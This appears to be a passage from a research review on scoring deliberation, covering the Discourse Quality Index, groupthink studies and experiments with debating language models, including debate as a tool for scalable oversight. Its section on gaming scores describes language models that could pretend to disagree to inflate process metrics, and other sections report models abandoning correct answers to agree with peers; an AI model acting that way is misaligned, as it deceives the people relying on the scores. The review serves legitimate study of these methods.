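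Organisers could gauge how serious this weakness is by adding checkable factual questions to the same survey. If the panels whose index rises most also correct the most factual mistakes, the index would be stronger evidence of sound judgment. If they don't, a rising index would show only that people's conclusions follow from their beliefs, and the city would still have to check whether those beliefs are true.

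## Does a well-conducted discussion predict a good result?

Process measures score how people conducted a discussion, whatever it concluded. For example, anyone can listen to a recording of the forest panel and hear whether its members interrupted one another, gave reasons and answered objections. Scoring the discussion doesn't require a known right answer, such as the number of nests in 2100, and the scores are ready soon after the discussion ends. People who disagree about the road may still agree that one panellist kept shouting the others down.

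A score for how well a panel conducted its discussion is evidence about its answer only if well-conducted discussions tend to produce better answers. That is plausible, since a panel that never lets its quietest member speak can't use what she knows. But a courteous and thorough panel may still trust a faulty traffic survey, and a panellist who is rude may still be right. To test the link, researchers need to score the conduct of discussions whose results they can also judge, and few studies have done this.

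### Scoring speeches

The best-known process measure is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). It draws on Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences. On this view people discover valid norms by giving and criticising reasons, so the index measures how closely a debate follows the rules for reasoning together in this way. Coders divide the debate into speeches and score the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen.

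| What coders score | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | An interruption disturbs the speaker | The speaker can take part freely |
| Level of justification | No reason | At least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | Appeal to a group's interests | Appeal to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
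| Respect for other people's demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | The speaker ignores them | The speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | The speaker sticks to a position | The speaker offers a compromise on the matter at hand |

A justification is complete if the speaker explains how the proposal would lead to the result. For example, "Close the road, because cars hit owls at night" is complete, but "Close the road, because of the owls" is not. A speaker who gives a second complete justification gets the top code.

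Two of the index's designers separately coded 56 speeches from a 1998 British House of Commons debate on women's issues. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgments (91.5 per cent). A third of the 504 judgments concerned items on which every speech got the same code (nobody offered a compromise, for example), and without them agreement was 87 per cent. On the level of justification, the item that comes closest to measuring the quality of the reasoning, they agreed on 73 per cent of speeches, with a kappa of 0.62. That is respectable, though coders who had not helped to design the index might agree less.

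It is less clear that the seven scores measure a single quality. Coders could score only nine of the speeches on every item that varied. In those nine, speakers who showed more respect for other people's demands tended to score lower on the other items. Steenbergen and colleagues suspect this reflects Britain's combative politics.

The index also has no pass mark. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, tried to set one by comparing debates with a model case, a Swiss parliamentary committee that discussed the country's languages in private. In the four stretches of that debate that outside coders had judged good deliberation, 68 per cent of contributions gave two or more complete justifications. The figure was 39 per cent across parliamentary debates in four countries, and 10 per cent in a Deliberative Poll of European citizens on migration. Yet 24 per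 cent of the parliamentary contributions were disrespectful, compared with 4 per cent of the citizens'. Whether the citizens deliberated better than the politicians depends on how much weight respect should have relative to justification. Anyone using the scores to predict good decisions would need to know which of the two contributes more to good decisions.

Other researchers use different criteria. In *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley (2007) counts open disagreement as a mark of good deliberation, along with equal participation, the use of sources and staying on topic. She applied these criteria to Pittsburgh residents discussing the city's half-empty schools and found that they often gave reasons for their opinions, but those opinions weren't necessarily about the subject they had come to discuss. A panel could likewise spend two days reasoning carefully about tourism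 and hardly mention the road.

Steenbergen and colleagues did not test whether higher-scoring debates lead to better decisions. They thought researchers should investigate the connection rather than assume it.

### Do the reasons support the conclusion?

Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer object that the index counts reasons without checking whether they are good enough. In their example from the 1998 debate, a member of parliament argued for taxing men and women separately because it would give abused women the courage to leave home. Steenbergen and colleagues classed this as a complete justification, but Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer argue that it supports the conclusion only weakly, since the effect might be small and separate taxation might do harm elsewhere. A speaker could reach the top code by adding another equally weak reason.

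They propose to ask whether a decision has adequate support. An evaluator first reconstructs each argument as a set of premises and a conclusion, adding unstated premises only where the speaker evidently relied on them. The test then depends on the kind of argument:

- In a deductive argument, the conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises.
- In an inductive argument, the premises must make the conclusion probable. A generalisation from an unrepresentative sample fails.
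- In a practical argument, which recommends an action, the premises must cover the action's other important consequences as well as the intended one.

Some forms of argument are weak however carefully people use them. For example, a panellist might argue for keeping the road open because the city has already spent so much on it, but the city can't recover that money either way.

Suppose the panel argues that the city should close the road because cars hit owls at night. This is a complete justification under the Discourse Quality Index, but it is inadequate under the support standard until the panel has considered how many owls the cars kill and how an ambulance would reach the village. The city learns much more about the quality of the decision from the second assessment, which it can make before it knows what happens to the owls.

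Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer regard adequate support as necessary for good decision-making but not sufficient. A panel that tossed a coin might choose correctly, but nobody would have reason to expect it to do so again. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, as when someone argues that Socrates is immortal because all men are. They suggest looking for contradictions between a speaker's arguments and examining the arguments behind doubtful premises. These checks will catch some false beliefs, but not one that the whole panel holds consistently.

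The standard also depends on the evaluator's values, because the evaluator must decide which neglected consequences are important enough to undermine an argument. Someone who cares mostly about wilderness may not notice that the panel overlooked the ambulance. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer offer a framework that others would need to turn into a working method, so we don't yet know how well evaluators would agree or whether decisions that meet the standard turn out better.

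### Foreign-policy crises

Psychologists have looked for a link between process and outcome in decisions made by presidents and their advisers. Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group want unanimity more than a realistic view of their options. With two colleagues, he then tested whether poor decision-making goes with poor results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They checked each for seven symptoms of defective decision-making:

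- an incomplete survey of the alternatives
- an incomplete survey of the objectives
- failure to re-examine the preferred choice
- failure to re-examine rejected alternatives
- a poor search for information
- bias in handling the information found
- no plans in case things went wrong

Outside experts rated each outcome for its effects on American interests and on international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both counts.

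Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, found something similar in 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with outcomes rated by 21 experts. How the group was structured and how it handled information were both related to the outcomes, while stress and time pressure mattered very little. This makes it less likely that careful discussion and good outcomes occurred together simply because some crises were calmer, although crises can also be easier in other ways.

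Hindsight is the more serious worry. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, notes that Herek and colleagues scored the symptoms and the outcomes independently. This stops a coder from adjusting one score to fit the other, but the coders still knew how the Cuban missile crisis ended. The historians whose accounts they relied on also knew the outcomes, and had more reason to look for neglected warnings after a disaster than after a success.

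Even a small bias of this kind could create the whole pattern. Suppose ten crises ended well and nine badly, and the presidents' advisers averaged three symptoms in both groups. If coders find one extra symptom in each failure and overlook one in each success, the averages become four for failures and two for successes. The study would report a strong link between process and outcome where none existed.

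The records can also be incomplete. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and found serious problems with the original analysis, which he blamed mainly on sources that new evidence had shown to be incomplete. Esser describes another difficulty with the same crisis. Janis treated it as a model of careful decision-making, but the psychologist Clark McCauley argued that the advisers made two decisions, settling quickly on a tough military response and only then weighing carefully what form it should take. A coder who rates only the discussion after the first decision will give the group a much better score.

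Experiments avoid hindsight, but many of them never measure whether the decision was good. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, describe one in which student teams dealt with a personnel crisis at a school. Teams whose leaders welcomed other views proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own. Both measures describe how the teams worked, so the experiment links the leader's conduct only to other parts of the process.

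The Good Judgment Project came closer to what is needed, because it randomly assigned forecasters to training and teamwork and then scored their forecasts against real events. But it compared whole procedures, so its results don't show whether, among teams following the same procedure, those that argued better also forecast better.

### Scoring debates between language models

Debates between language models are easier to study because researchers can run hundreds of them and record every change of position. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) develops process measures for such debates and compares them with human preferences and correct answers.

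Language models took part in three kinds of debate. In one, they played groups with a stake in city planning, using interviews from Miami. In another, they played American politicians discussing ideological statements. In the third, they answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, where the right answers are known. Each model first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence, and could revise its own answer. A debate ended when the models agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the final answer.

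On questions of opinion, each agent takes a stance x from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Another model rates the reasoning in each message with a score q from 0 to 1. With A agents and T rounds,

engagement = Σ (q × size of the change in x) / (A × (T − 1))

Engagement is a sum over every agent in every round after the first. It is high when agents change their stances a lot and justify the changes well.

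To measure influence, the researchers give an agent credit whenever another agent moves closer to the stance it took in the previous round. The credit equals the q of the agent that moved. If pₐ is agent a's share of all the credit, then

influence asymmetry = 1 + Σ pₐ ln(pₐ) / ln(A)

This is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.

Suppose three agents debate closing the forest road and begin with stances of 2, 0 and −1. In the next round their stances are 2, 1 and 1, and every message has a q of 0.8. Engagement is 0.8 × (0 + 1 + 2) / 3, or 0.8. Both agents that changed moved closer to the first agent's earlier stance and to no one else's, so the first agent gets all the credit and the asymmetry is 1. It would be 1 whether the first agent had bullied the others or was the only one that knew where the owls nest. Pitre and colleagues accept that unequal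 influence can be good when one agent knows the answer. They gave their agents different roles, such as sceptic and verifier, so that each would have something to contribute.

There are two more process measures. Responsiveness measures how often agents move towards the average of the others, again weighted by q. Balance is high when agents converge gradually, and low when they converge all at once or when their disagreement keeps growing and shrinking.

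The researchers then spoiled some of the political debates on purpose, to see whether the right measure would fall.

| What the agents did | Measure that should fall | How far it fell | Largest fall in another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changed position | Engagement | 81% | 22% |
| Ignored one another | Responsiveness | 79% | 21% |
| Let one agent dominate | Equality of influence | 83% | 34% |
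| Agreed too early | Balance | 76% | 33% |

The measures can evidently distinguish these faults, which a single overall score could not do. But some of the result is true by definition, because engagement counts changes of position and so has to fall when agents stop changing position.

### What the match with human judgment shows

Pitre and colleagues showed annotators 60 pairs of debates on each of the two subjects without correct answers and asked which debate in each pair was the better deliberation. The debate with the better average on the four process measures was the one most annotators chose in 70 to 75 per cent of pairs, depending on the subject and the model. Choosing by whether the agents had reached consensus matched the annotators in only 51 to 57 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Using a language model as judge matched them in 56 to 63 per cent. With 60 pairs,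 a figure of 73 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the process measures probably do match annotators' choices better than consensus does, but how much better is uncertain.

However, the researchers had told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and the coherence of the interaction. Three of those are almost exactly what the measures score. The match shows that the measures capture what people see when they look for these qualities. It doesn't show that people would have chosen the same qualities without being told, let alone that debates with these qualities reach better conclusions. A fairer test would be to ask a separate group of annotators which debate they would rather rely on, without suggesting any criteria.

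### What the match with correct answers shows

On MMLU-Pro, better-conducted debates tended to reach the correct answer more often. The average process score correlated at 0.52 to 0.57 with whether the final answer was correct, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus and 0.35 to 0.39 for the model acting as judge. When most agents started with a wrong answer, debates with high process scores ended with the right one in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for debates with low scores.

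This is better evidence than the crisis studies, because the correct answers are beyond dispute and the formulas are the same for every debate. But the result has at least three other possible explanations.

The engagement score counts changes of answer, and a group that starts with a wrong majority can't recover without them unless the moderator overrules it. Debates in which nobody changes an answer therefore get low scores and almost never recover. Suppose that whenever anyone changed an answer, the group had a 74 per cent chance of recovering, however well or badly the agents argued. If nobody changed an answer in 46 per cent of the low-scoring debates, the recovery rate for low-scoring debates would be 0.54 × 74, or 40 per cent. Changes of answer would then explain the whole gap between high- and low-scoring debates, with no difference in the quality of argument. Pitre and colleagues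 don't report how many debates began with a wrong majority, or the cutoff between high and low scores. It would also help to know how often high-scoring debates began with a correct majority and ended with a wrong answer.

The ratings of reasoning could also explain part of the correlation. A model that can solve an exam question will tend to give higher ratings to reasoning that leads to the right answer, and these ratings enter the engagement, responsiveness and influence scores. The process measures would then partly reflect the rater's own knowledge of the answer, which no rater has for the forest road. But the ratings can't easily explain the whole correlation. Equality of influence had the highest correlation of the four measures, at 0.50 to 0.55, and it depends on each agent's share of the credit, so raising all the ratings by the same proportion wouldn't change it. The researchers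 could settle this by recalculating the scores with every q set to 1.

Finally, the responsiveness score can reward conformity. On multiple-choice questions, an agent earns credit for switching to an answer that more of the other agents support. Suppose four agents choose a wrong answer and one chooses the right one. If the one switches to the wrong answer, it earns credit. If the four switch to the right answer one at a time, only the last two earn credit, because the first leaves a more popular answer and the second moves between equally popular ones. Only the rating of the reasoning lowers the score for thoughtless agreement, and it may lower it only slightly. When the researchers made agents in the political debates agree without evidence, responsiveness fell by just 31 per cent.

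Accuracy also stopped improving, or got worse, at high values of several measures. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents can change their minds too often or be too responsive. So a very low score is some reason to distrust a debate, but the highest-scoring debate may not be the best.

The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 14B, three models from 2024 that much stronger ones had replaced by the time it was published. Stronger models may start from a wrong majority less often on exam questions. They may also defend a wrong answer more persuasively, which would make the ratings of reasoning less useful. The study also compares debates only with one another, so it doesn't show whether debating is more accurate than taking a vote.

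Pitre and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostic tools, not guarantees that a conclusion is correct. As diagnostics, they can detect imbalances that would be missed by asking participants whether they are happy with the result. In the political debates, agents built from the same model ended up more satisfied than agents in mixed groups (0.56 against 0.35), although their debates were less balanced.

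### When people try to score well

All these results come from participants who were not trying to score well. If the city paid or trained panellists to get high scores, the scores might rise without any improvement in the panel's thinking.

The Discourse Quality Index would be easy to exploit. When an opponent raised a concern about pension funding in the 1998 debate, the minister Harriet Harman replied that the opponent "raises an important issue", which a review was discussing with actuaries. Coders gave this the top code for respect towards counterarguments. Harman may have meant it, but a panellist who had studied the coding rules could begin every reply with the same words, mention the common good and always give two reasons. Habermas's theory requires speakers to be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the index because coders can't observe what a speaker really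 wants.

Language models could stage an even more convincing discussion. Three agents that favour closing the road from the start, and have no reason to change their minds, get an engagement score of zero. They would score much higher, and reach the same conclusion, if they pretended to disagree and then slowly converged, with each taking a turn at persuading the others. A developer who trained models to maximise the scores could produce this deception without intending it, because the training would strengthen whatever behaviour raised them.

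Training panels to score well can also improve their judgment, because a panellist who has to state the best objection to her own view may discover that the objection is right. To find out which effect is stronger, the city could train half of its panels, chosen at random, and then give every panel checkable questions about nests. Observers would score the discussions without knowing the answers or which panels had been trained. If the trained panels got higher scores but were no more accurate, they would have learned only to sound like good deliberators. If they were also more accurate, that would be evidence that teaching people to discuss well improves their answers, at least on questions about nests.

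## What do experiments with debating language models show?

A city could run an experiment like that on only a few panels, because each one needs twelve residents for two days. It also can't make the residents forget their discussion of the road and start over. With language models, researchers can run many discussions, restart one from the same point, replace an argument with meaningless filler to see whether it made a difference, and put any combination of models in a group.

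Experiments with debating language models use two main designs. In debate before a judge, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A good result in one design is weak evidence about the other, because choosing between two answers is a different task from correcting one's own.

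### Arguing before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the courtroom design in *AI safety via debate* so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the more true and useful information. The proposal relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If one model tells the forest panel that cars have killed half of the owls, its opponent can point to the page of the survey that shows otherwise, and the panel only has to check that page.

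In an early demonstration, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Without a debate, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when two debaters that could see the whole image chose the pixels, each to support its own answer.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Without a debate, model judges were right 48 per cent of the time and human judges 60 per cent, little better than guessing. With a debate, the figures were 76 and 88 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, presumably because each debater had an opponent who could expose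 its mistakes.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random. This is a weak comparison, because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer and nobody contradicts them. Debate also did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results on the other tasks were mixed. A survey of this research, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), adds that Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from extra turns.

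Later experiments used claims that people dispute. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Participants were about 10 per cent more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing one adviser, and the gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes a less encouraging experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in which one model calmly stated a true answer and another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion. The model acting as judge often chose the false answer with high confidence. The debate lasted only one round, so the calm model had little chance to reply.

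The researchers could score the judges on the COVID-19 claims because evidence can settle those claims, even though people disagree about them. In all of these experiments, one debater was defending the right answer, and in the most successful ones that debater could quote a text to prove it. A debate about the forest road could help the panel in the same way if the dispute were about what the traffic survey found, but neither debater could quote a text to prove how many nests there will be in 2100.

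### Why a vote is the right comparison

Multi-agent debate usually ends with a vote among the models. If five models debate and vote, and the result is more accurate than one model's answer, the improvement may come from the debate or from having five answers. The independent baseline is a vote on the models' first answers, given before they read one another's.

The baseline should also use as much computation as the debate. Five models that answer once and then revise twice produce 15 answers, so they should be compared with a majority vote among 15 models that don't interact. Suppose each model has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering a yes/no question correctly. A majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 15 is right 79 per cent of the time. If a debate among five models produced the right final answer 75 per cent of the time, it would be more accurate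 than a vote of five but less accurate than a vote of 15.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, which takes less computation, on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. Each group consisted of five copies of one small model. The table gives average accuracy with and without the arithmetic test, for debates in which every copy read all the answers and revised its own twice.

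| | Qwen 2.5 7B, all seven | Qwen, without arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | Llama, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model answering alone | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Debate, then vote | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

Debate looks useful compared with a single model, but the vote did as well or better with a third as many answers. For Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99 per cent and the debate scored 76. The two were level on the other six benchmarks. Longer debates did worse, with Qwen's average falling to 70.5 per cent after five rounds.

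Choi and colleagues found much the same with a 32-billion-parameter model, though they tested it on only two benchmarks. When they gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored about two points higher than the vote on medical questions. With a different set of roles, debate scored 13 points lower than the vote on school mathematics. Other researchers have compared methods at equal cost, and Qian reports that the best method in one such study depended on the budget.

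### The unchanged-expected-belief argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent gives a weight to every possible answer, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent reads the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each agent answers, then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. If four are right, its weights become 7 and 3, and its belief in the right answer rises to 70 per cent. If only two are right, its weights become 5 and 5, and its belief falls to 50 per cent. On average, three of the five will be right, which gives weights of 6 and 4 and leaves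 its belief at 60 per cent.

In general, let an agent have a total weight of S and a belief of p in the right answer, and let it read n answers. If the agents who gave them also have an average belief of p, it can expect np of those answers to be right, so

expected new belief = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. Its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. A particular debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts average out across many debates.

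The accuracy of the majority vote can still change, and in this example it falls slightly. Before the exchange, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one round, each agent is on average as accurate as before, but the majority is right only 66.7 per cent of the time. The same set of answers has influenced all five agents, so their mistakes are now correlated and voting removes fewer of them. The arithmetic results fit this pattern. A single copy of Qwen was right 81 per cent of the time and a vote of five was right 99 per cent of the time, but after two rounds of debate the vote had lost its advantage.

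The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Agents respond only to how many others gave each answer, so a good argument counts for no more than a bad one.
- They give every answer they read the same weight, whoever gave it.
- Each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. A version for mixed groups drops this condition, and there a measure of the group's collective belief stays constant instead.

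Supporters of deliberation reject the first assumption, because they think people can recognise a good reason when they hear one. If a right answer comes with a proof and a wrong one doesn't, agents should give the right answer more weight, and their expected belief in it will rise. The theorem therefore shows what discussion is worth only when participants treat one another's arguments as votes, so it can't show that exchanging reasons is useless.

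Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of debating language models stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. They then changed the rules so that an agent that had once given the right answer could not abandon it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic had risen from 50 to 68 per cent. Because that rule requires already knowing the answers, they also tested a usable substitute, in which agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer. This raised Qwen's average to 76.3 per cent, still just below the plain vote.

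### When debate helps and when it does harm

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three benchmarks. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions after debating. Seven did worse on a broad set of exam questions, and six did better on school mathematics. The changes ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 5.6, but many were small enough to be due to chance.

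Among the models that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This could happen even if right answers are no easier to argue away than wrong ones. If a group is right 80 per cent of the time and every answer has a 10 per cent chance of changing, then out of 100 answers, on average eight will go from right to wrong and at most two from wrong to right. Random changes like these still lower accuracy, so discussion has to favour the right answer quite strongly to keep accuracy from falling.

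Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member of the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models were being agreeable, so they told the models they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, got a very different result with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The models had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. The models proposed a full solution, debated the roles one character at a time, and then voted on each role.

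| Characters in the puzzle | Group fully right before debate | Group fully right after | Average member fully right before | Average member fully right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

Voting was a weak baseline for comparison with debate here. Before the debate, the groups' combined answers were right less often than their average member's, probably because weak models outvoted strong ones. Voting helps only when the members lean towards the right answer, and on these puzzles most did not.

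The puzzles also have answers that one member can prove to the others, which is when human groups can follow a single correct member. Answers to common-sense questions can't be proved this way, and this may explain much of the difference between the two studies. But the debate also took the models through each puzzle character by character, and that alone might have helped them. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. A better control would have each model work through the characters on its own, for the same number of steps, and then vote.

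Even on these puzzles, the models usually stayed with the majority. When most of the group was right, its members in the majority stayed right more than 97 per cent of the time. When a model belonged to a wrong majority, the two strongest models corrected their answers in 34 and 30 per cent of cases, and one weak model in under 4 per cent. Groups that began without a clear majority ended up more accurate, other things being equal. Extra rounds, a different order of discussion and visible confidence scores made no significant difference. Larger groups did better, but Wu and colleagues had enlarged them by adding the strongest model, so size may not be the reason.

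These studies suggest that debate is most useful when at least one member can find the answer, the others can check it, and no majority has already settled on a wrong answer. An organiser who doesn't know the answer can see whether the group is split but not whether a majority is wrong.

### Copies of one model with the same evidence

Debating groups often consist of copies of one model with different instructions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One played a sceptic, one an advocate for the claim and one a subject expert. They gave separate verdicts, read one another's arguments and could then revise their verdicts.

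The second round added little. Ji used numerical representations of the text to measure how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything the copies had already written. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across benchmarks. The sceptic was more independent on some benchmarks, but the other two could outvote it.

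Rewriting the roles did not solve the problem. Ji tried seven alternative sets of instructions on 120 new examples, and the group got 49 of the examples wrong under every set, including the original. The best alternative corrected seven errors, all in cases where the group had previously declined to give a verdict. It made the group more willing to give a verdict but provided no new information about the evidence.

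The study provides less evidence about whether debate improves accuracy. Across six benchmarks, the group's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single model's to 4.4 points below it, but the single model was GPT-5 mini, a different system. When Ji replaced it with a reasoning model on the benchmark with the largest gain, the group went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. A comparison within the group is more favourable to discussion. On one benchmark, copies shown the previous round were right 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for copies that were not.

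Discussion among copies of a model can therefore bring up a detail that one copy missed, but it can't supply a fact that none of them has. Ji suggests using different models or giving each agent different evidence, though the study tested neither.

### More agreement, same opinions

When questions have no right answer, researchers can't measure accuracy, but they can test whether discussion changes anything. Qian gave 50 questions from international opinion surveys to groups of two or three models. One question asked whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some groups were made up of copies of one model, some of related models from one company, and some of models from different companies.

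Each model first chose an answer and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. In every later turn, it replied to another member, stated how much it agreed with that member's message, and gave its current answer and position. The other members saw only the reply. For each turn, Qian told the model to be friendly and seek common ground, told it to be hostile and test the other member's position, or gave no instruction about tone.

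Tone greatly affected how often the models reported strong agreement. They did so in 9.5 to 19.3 per cent of replies under hostile instructions, depending on the group, and in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent under friendly ones. A separate model judged the replies without seeing these reports, and its judgments mostly matched them, so the content of the replies had changed too.

A model's last choice was the same as its first in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. This may be partly because the models often had little to argue about. Even without any instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with most of the messages they received.

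Qian therefore forced some disagreement in groups of models from different companies by privately instructing one member to oppose the message it was answering. The other member then reported some disagreement in 76 per cent of its replies, compared with 26 per cent in ordinary debates. But it changed its answer in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent in the ordinary debates.

A model might agree less strongly with its answer without abandoning it. To test this, Qian showed two of the models their own earlier paragraphs and asked them to rate how much they still agreed, from 1 to 7. In one version, the model had just read the other member's real argument. In the other, it had just read a neutral sentence about procedure, repeated to about the length of the argument. Everything else was identical, so neither being asked again nor having more text to read could explain a difference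 in the ratings.

When the other member disagreed, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually moved from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" with its earlier paragraph. In cases where both sides still disagreed, its average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the real argument. The other model, Inkling, barely moved. So the messages had some effect on Qwen, but the filler control can't show that their reasoning caused it, because a bare statement of disagreement might have had the same effect. Qian notes that Hao and colleagues (2026) use a design that can help with this problem, in which some models see only the others' positions and some also see their reasons.

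The probabilities the models assigned to each answer suggest why they so rarely changed their answers. Before Qwen had stated an answer, it gave the one it went on to choose an average probability of 46 per cent. Once its own answer was part of the conversation, the average was 93 per cent. Qian attributes this increase simply to Qwen having stated an answer, not to the debate.

The tone of the transcripts did not match what happened to the models' answers. An organiser who judged by tone might wrongly conclude that friendly discussion had brought the group together or that hostile discussion had divided it.

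### What disappears during a discussion

A group may also lose information as it talks. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 disputed issues in the news. GPT-5 broke the background of each case into short facts and marked those whose omission could change someone's judgment. The researchers gave four agents different, overlapping sets of facts and told each to argue for yes or no. The agents wrote opening posts, then revised them over three rounds.

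The main measure compares the facts the agents started with to the facts in their latest posts. It divides the number of facts in both sets by the number in either, so 1 means that nothing was lost. For a single agent this is a flawed measure of memory, because learning a new fact lowers the score. An agent that starts with five facts, keeps two and adopts one from another agent scores 2/6, but it would have scored 2/5 without the new fact. The figures for the whole group avoid this problem, because a fact counts as surviving if any agent still mentions it.

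By that measure, almost every critical fact appeared in the opening posts, but between 22 and 73 per cent had disappeared after three rounds, depending on the model, the subject and who could read whose posts. Rewriting alone causes some loss, which Wan and colleagues measured by having agents revise their posts three times without seeing anyone else's. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19 per cent of the critical facts when revising alone and 68 per cent when every agent read all the others' posts.

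The researchers measured the variety of opinion with entropy, −Σ p ln(p), where p is the share of agents giving each answer, yes or no. For four agents, entropy is 0.69 if they split evenly, 0.56 if they split three to one, and 0 if they all agree. Entropy fell from round to round, so the agents agreed more as they mentioned fewer of the facts. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but made little difference to how many facts they mentioned. Mixing models from three companies helped more. The mixed groups kept 60 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 36 per cent for groups of three GPT models.

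This convergence seems to conflict with Qian's finding that models rarely change their answers, but the difference probably comes from how the models got their starting opinions. Qian's models chose their own and kept them, while Wan and colleagues assigned opinions that some of the models would not have chosen. In 59 to 76 per cent of cases, the final majority matched the answer that the same model gave when asked directly, though on yes/no questions chance alone would produce many of those matches. In both studies, then, models may tend to finish near the view they would have held without discussion.

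The loss of facts does not prove that the groups judged worse, since a short post can leave out a fact that influenced its writer. Wan and colleagues tested whether they did, using easier moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. After a discussion, the group was wrong in 19 per cent of them. But the group could not have done better than the single model, because the researchers had chosen only cases that the model got right. A fairer test would use all the cases and count both the errors that discussion corrected and those it introduced.

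The design also prevented agents from recovering a fact once it had dropped out of every post. In later rounds, each agent received the question, its own last post and the posts it was allowed to read, but not its original list of facts. Wan and colleagues suggest giving agents a shared record of the evidence, a change that would be easy to test.

### What carries over to human groups

The percentages in these studies don't apply to people. Qian's models rarely changed their answers, but the Deliberative Poll in Dallas shifted some opinions sharply in one weekend. A resident who leaves the owls out of one speech can still remember them the next morning. Twelve residents also differ in ways that copies of a model do not. One may drive the road every day and another may know where the owls nest, so their discussion can bring in facts most of the panel hasn't heard.

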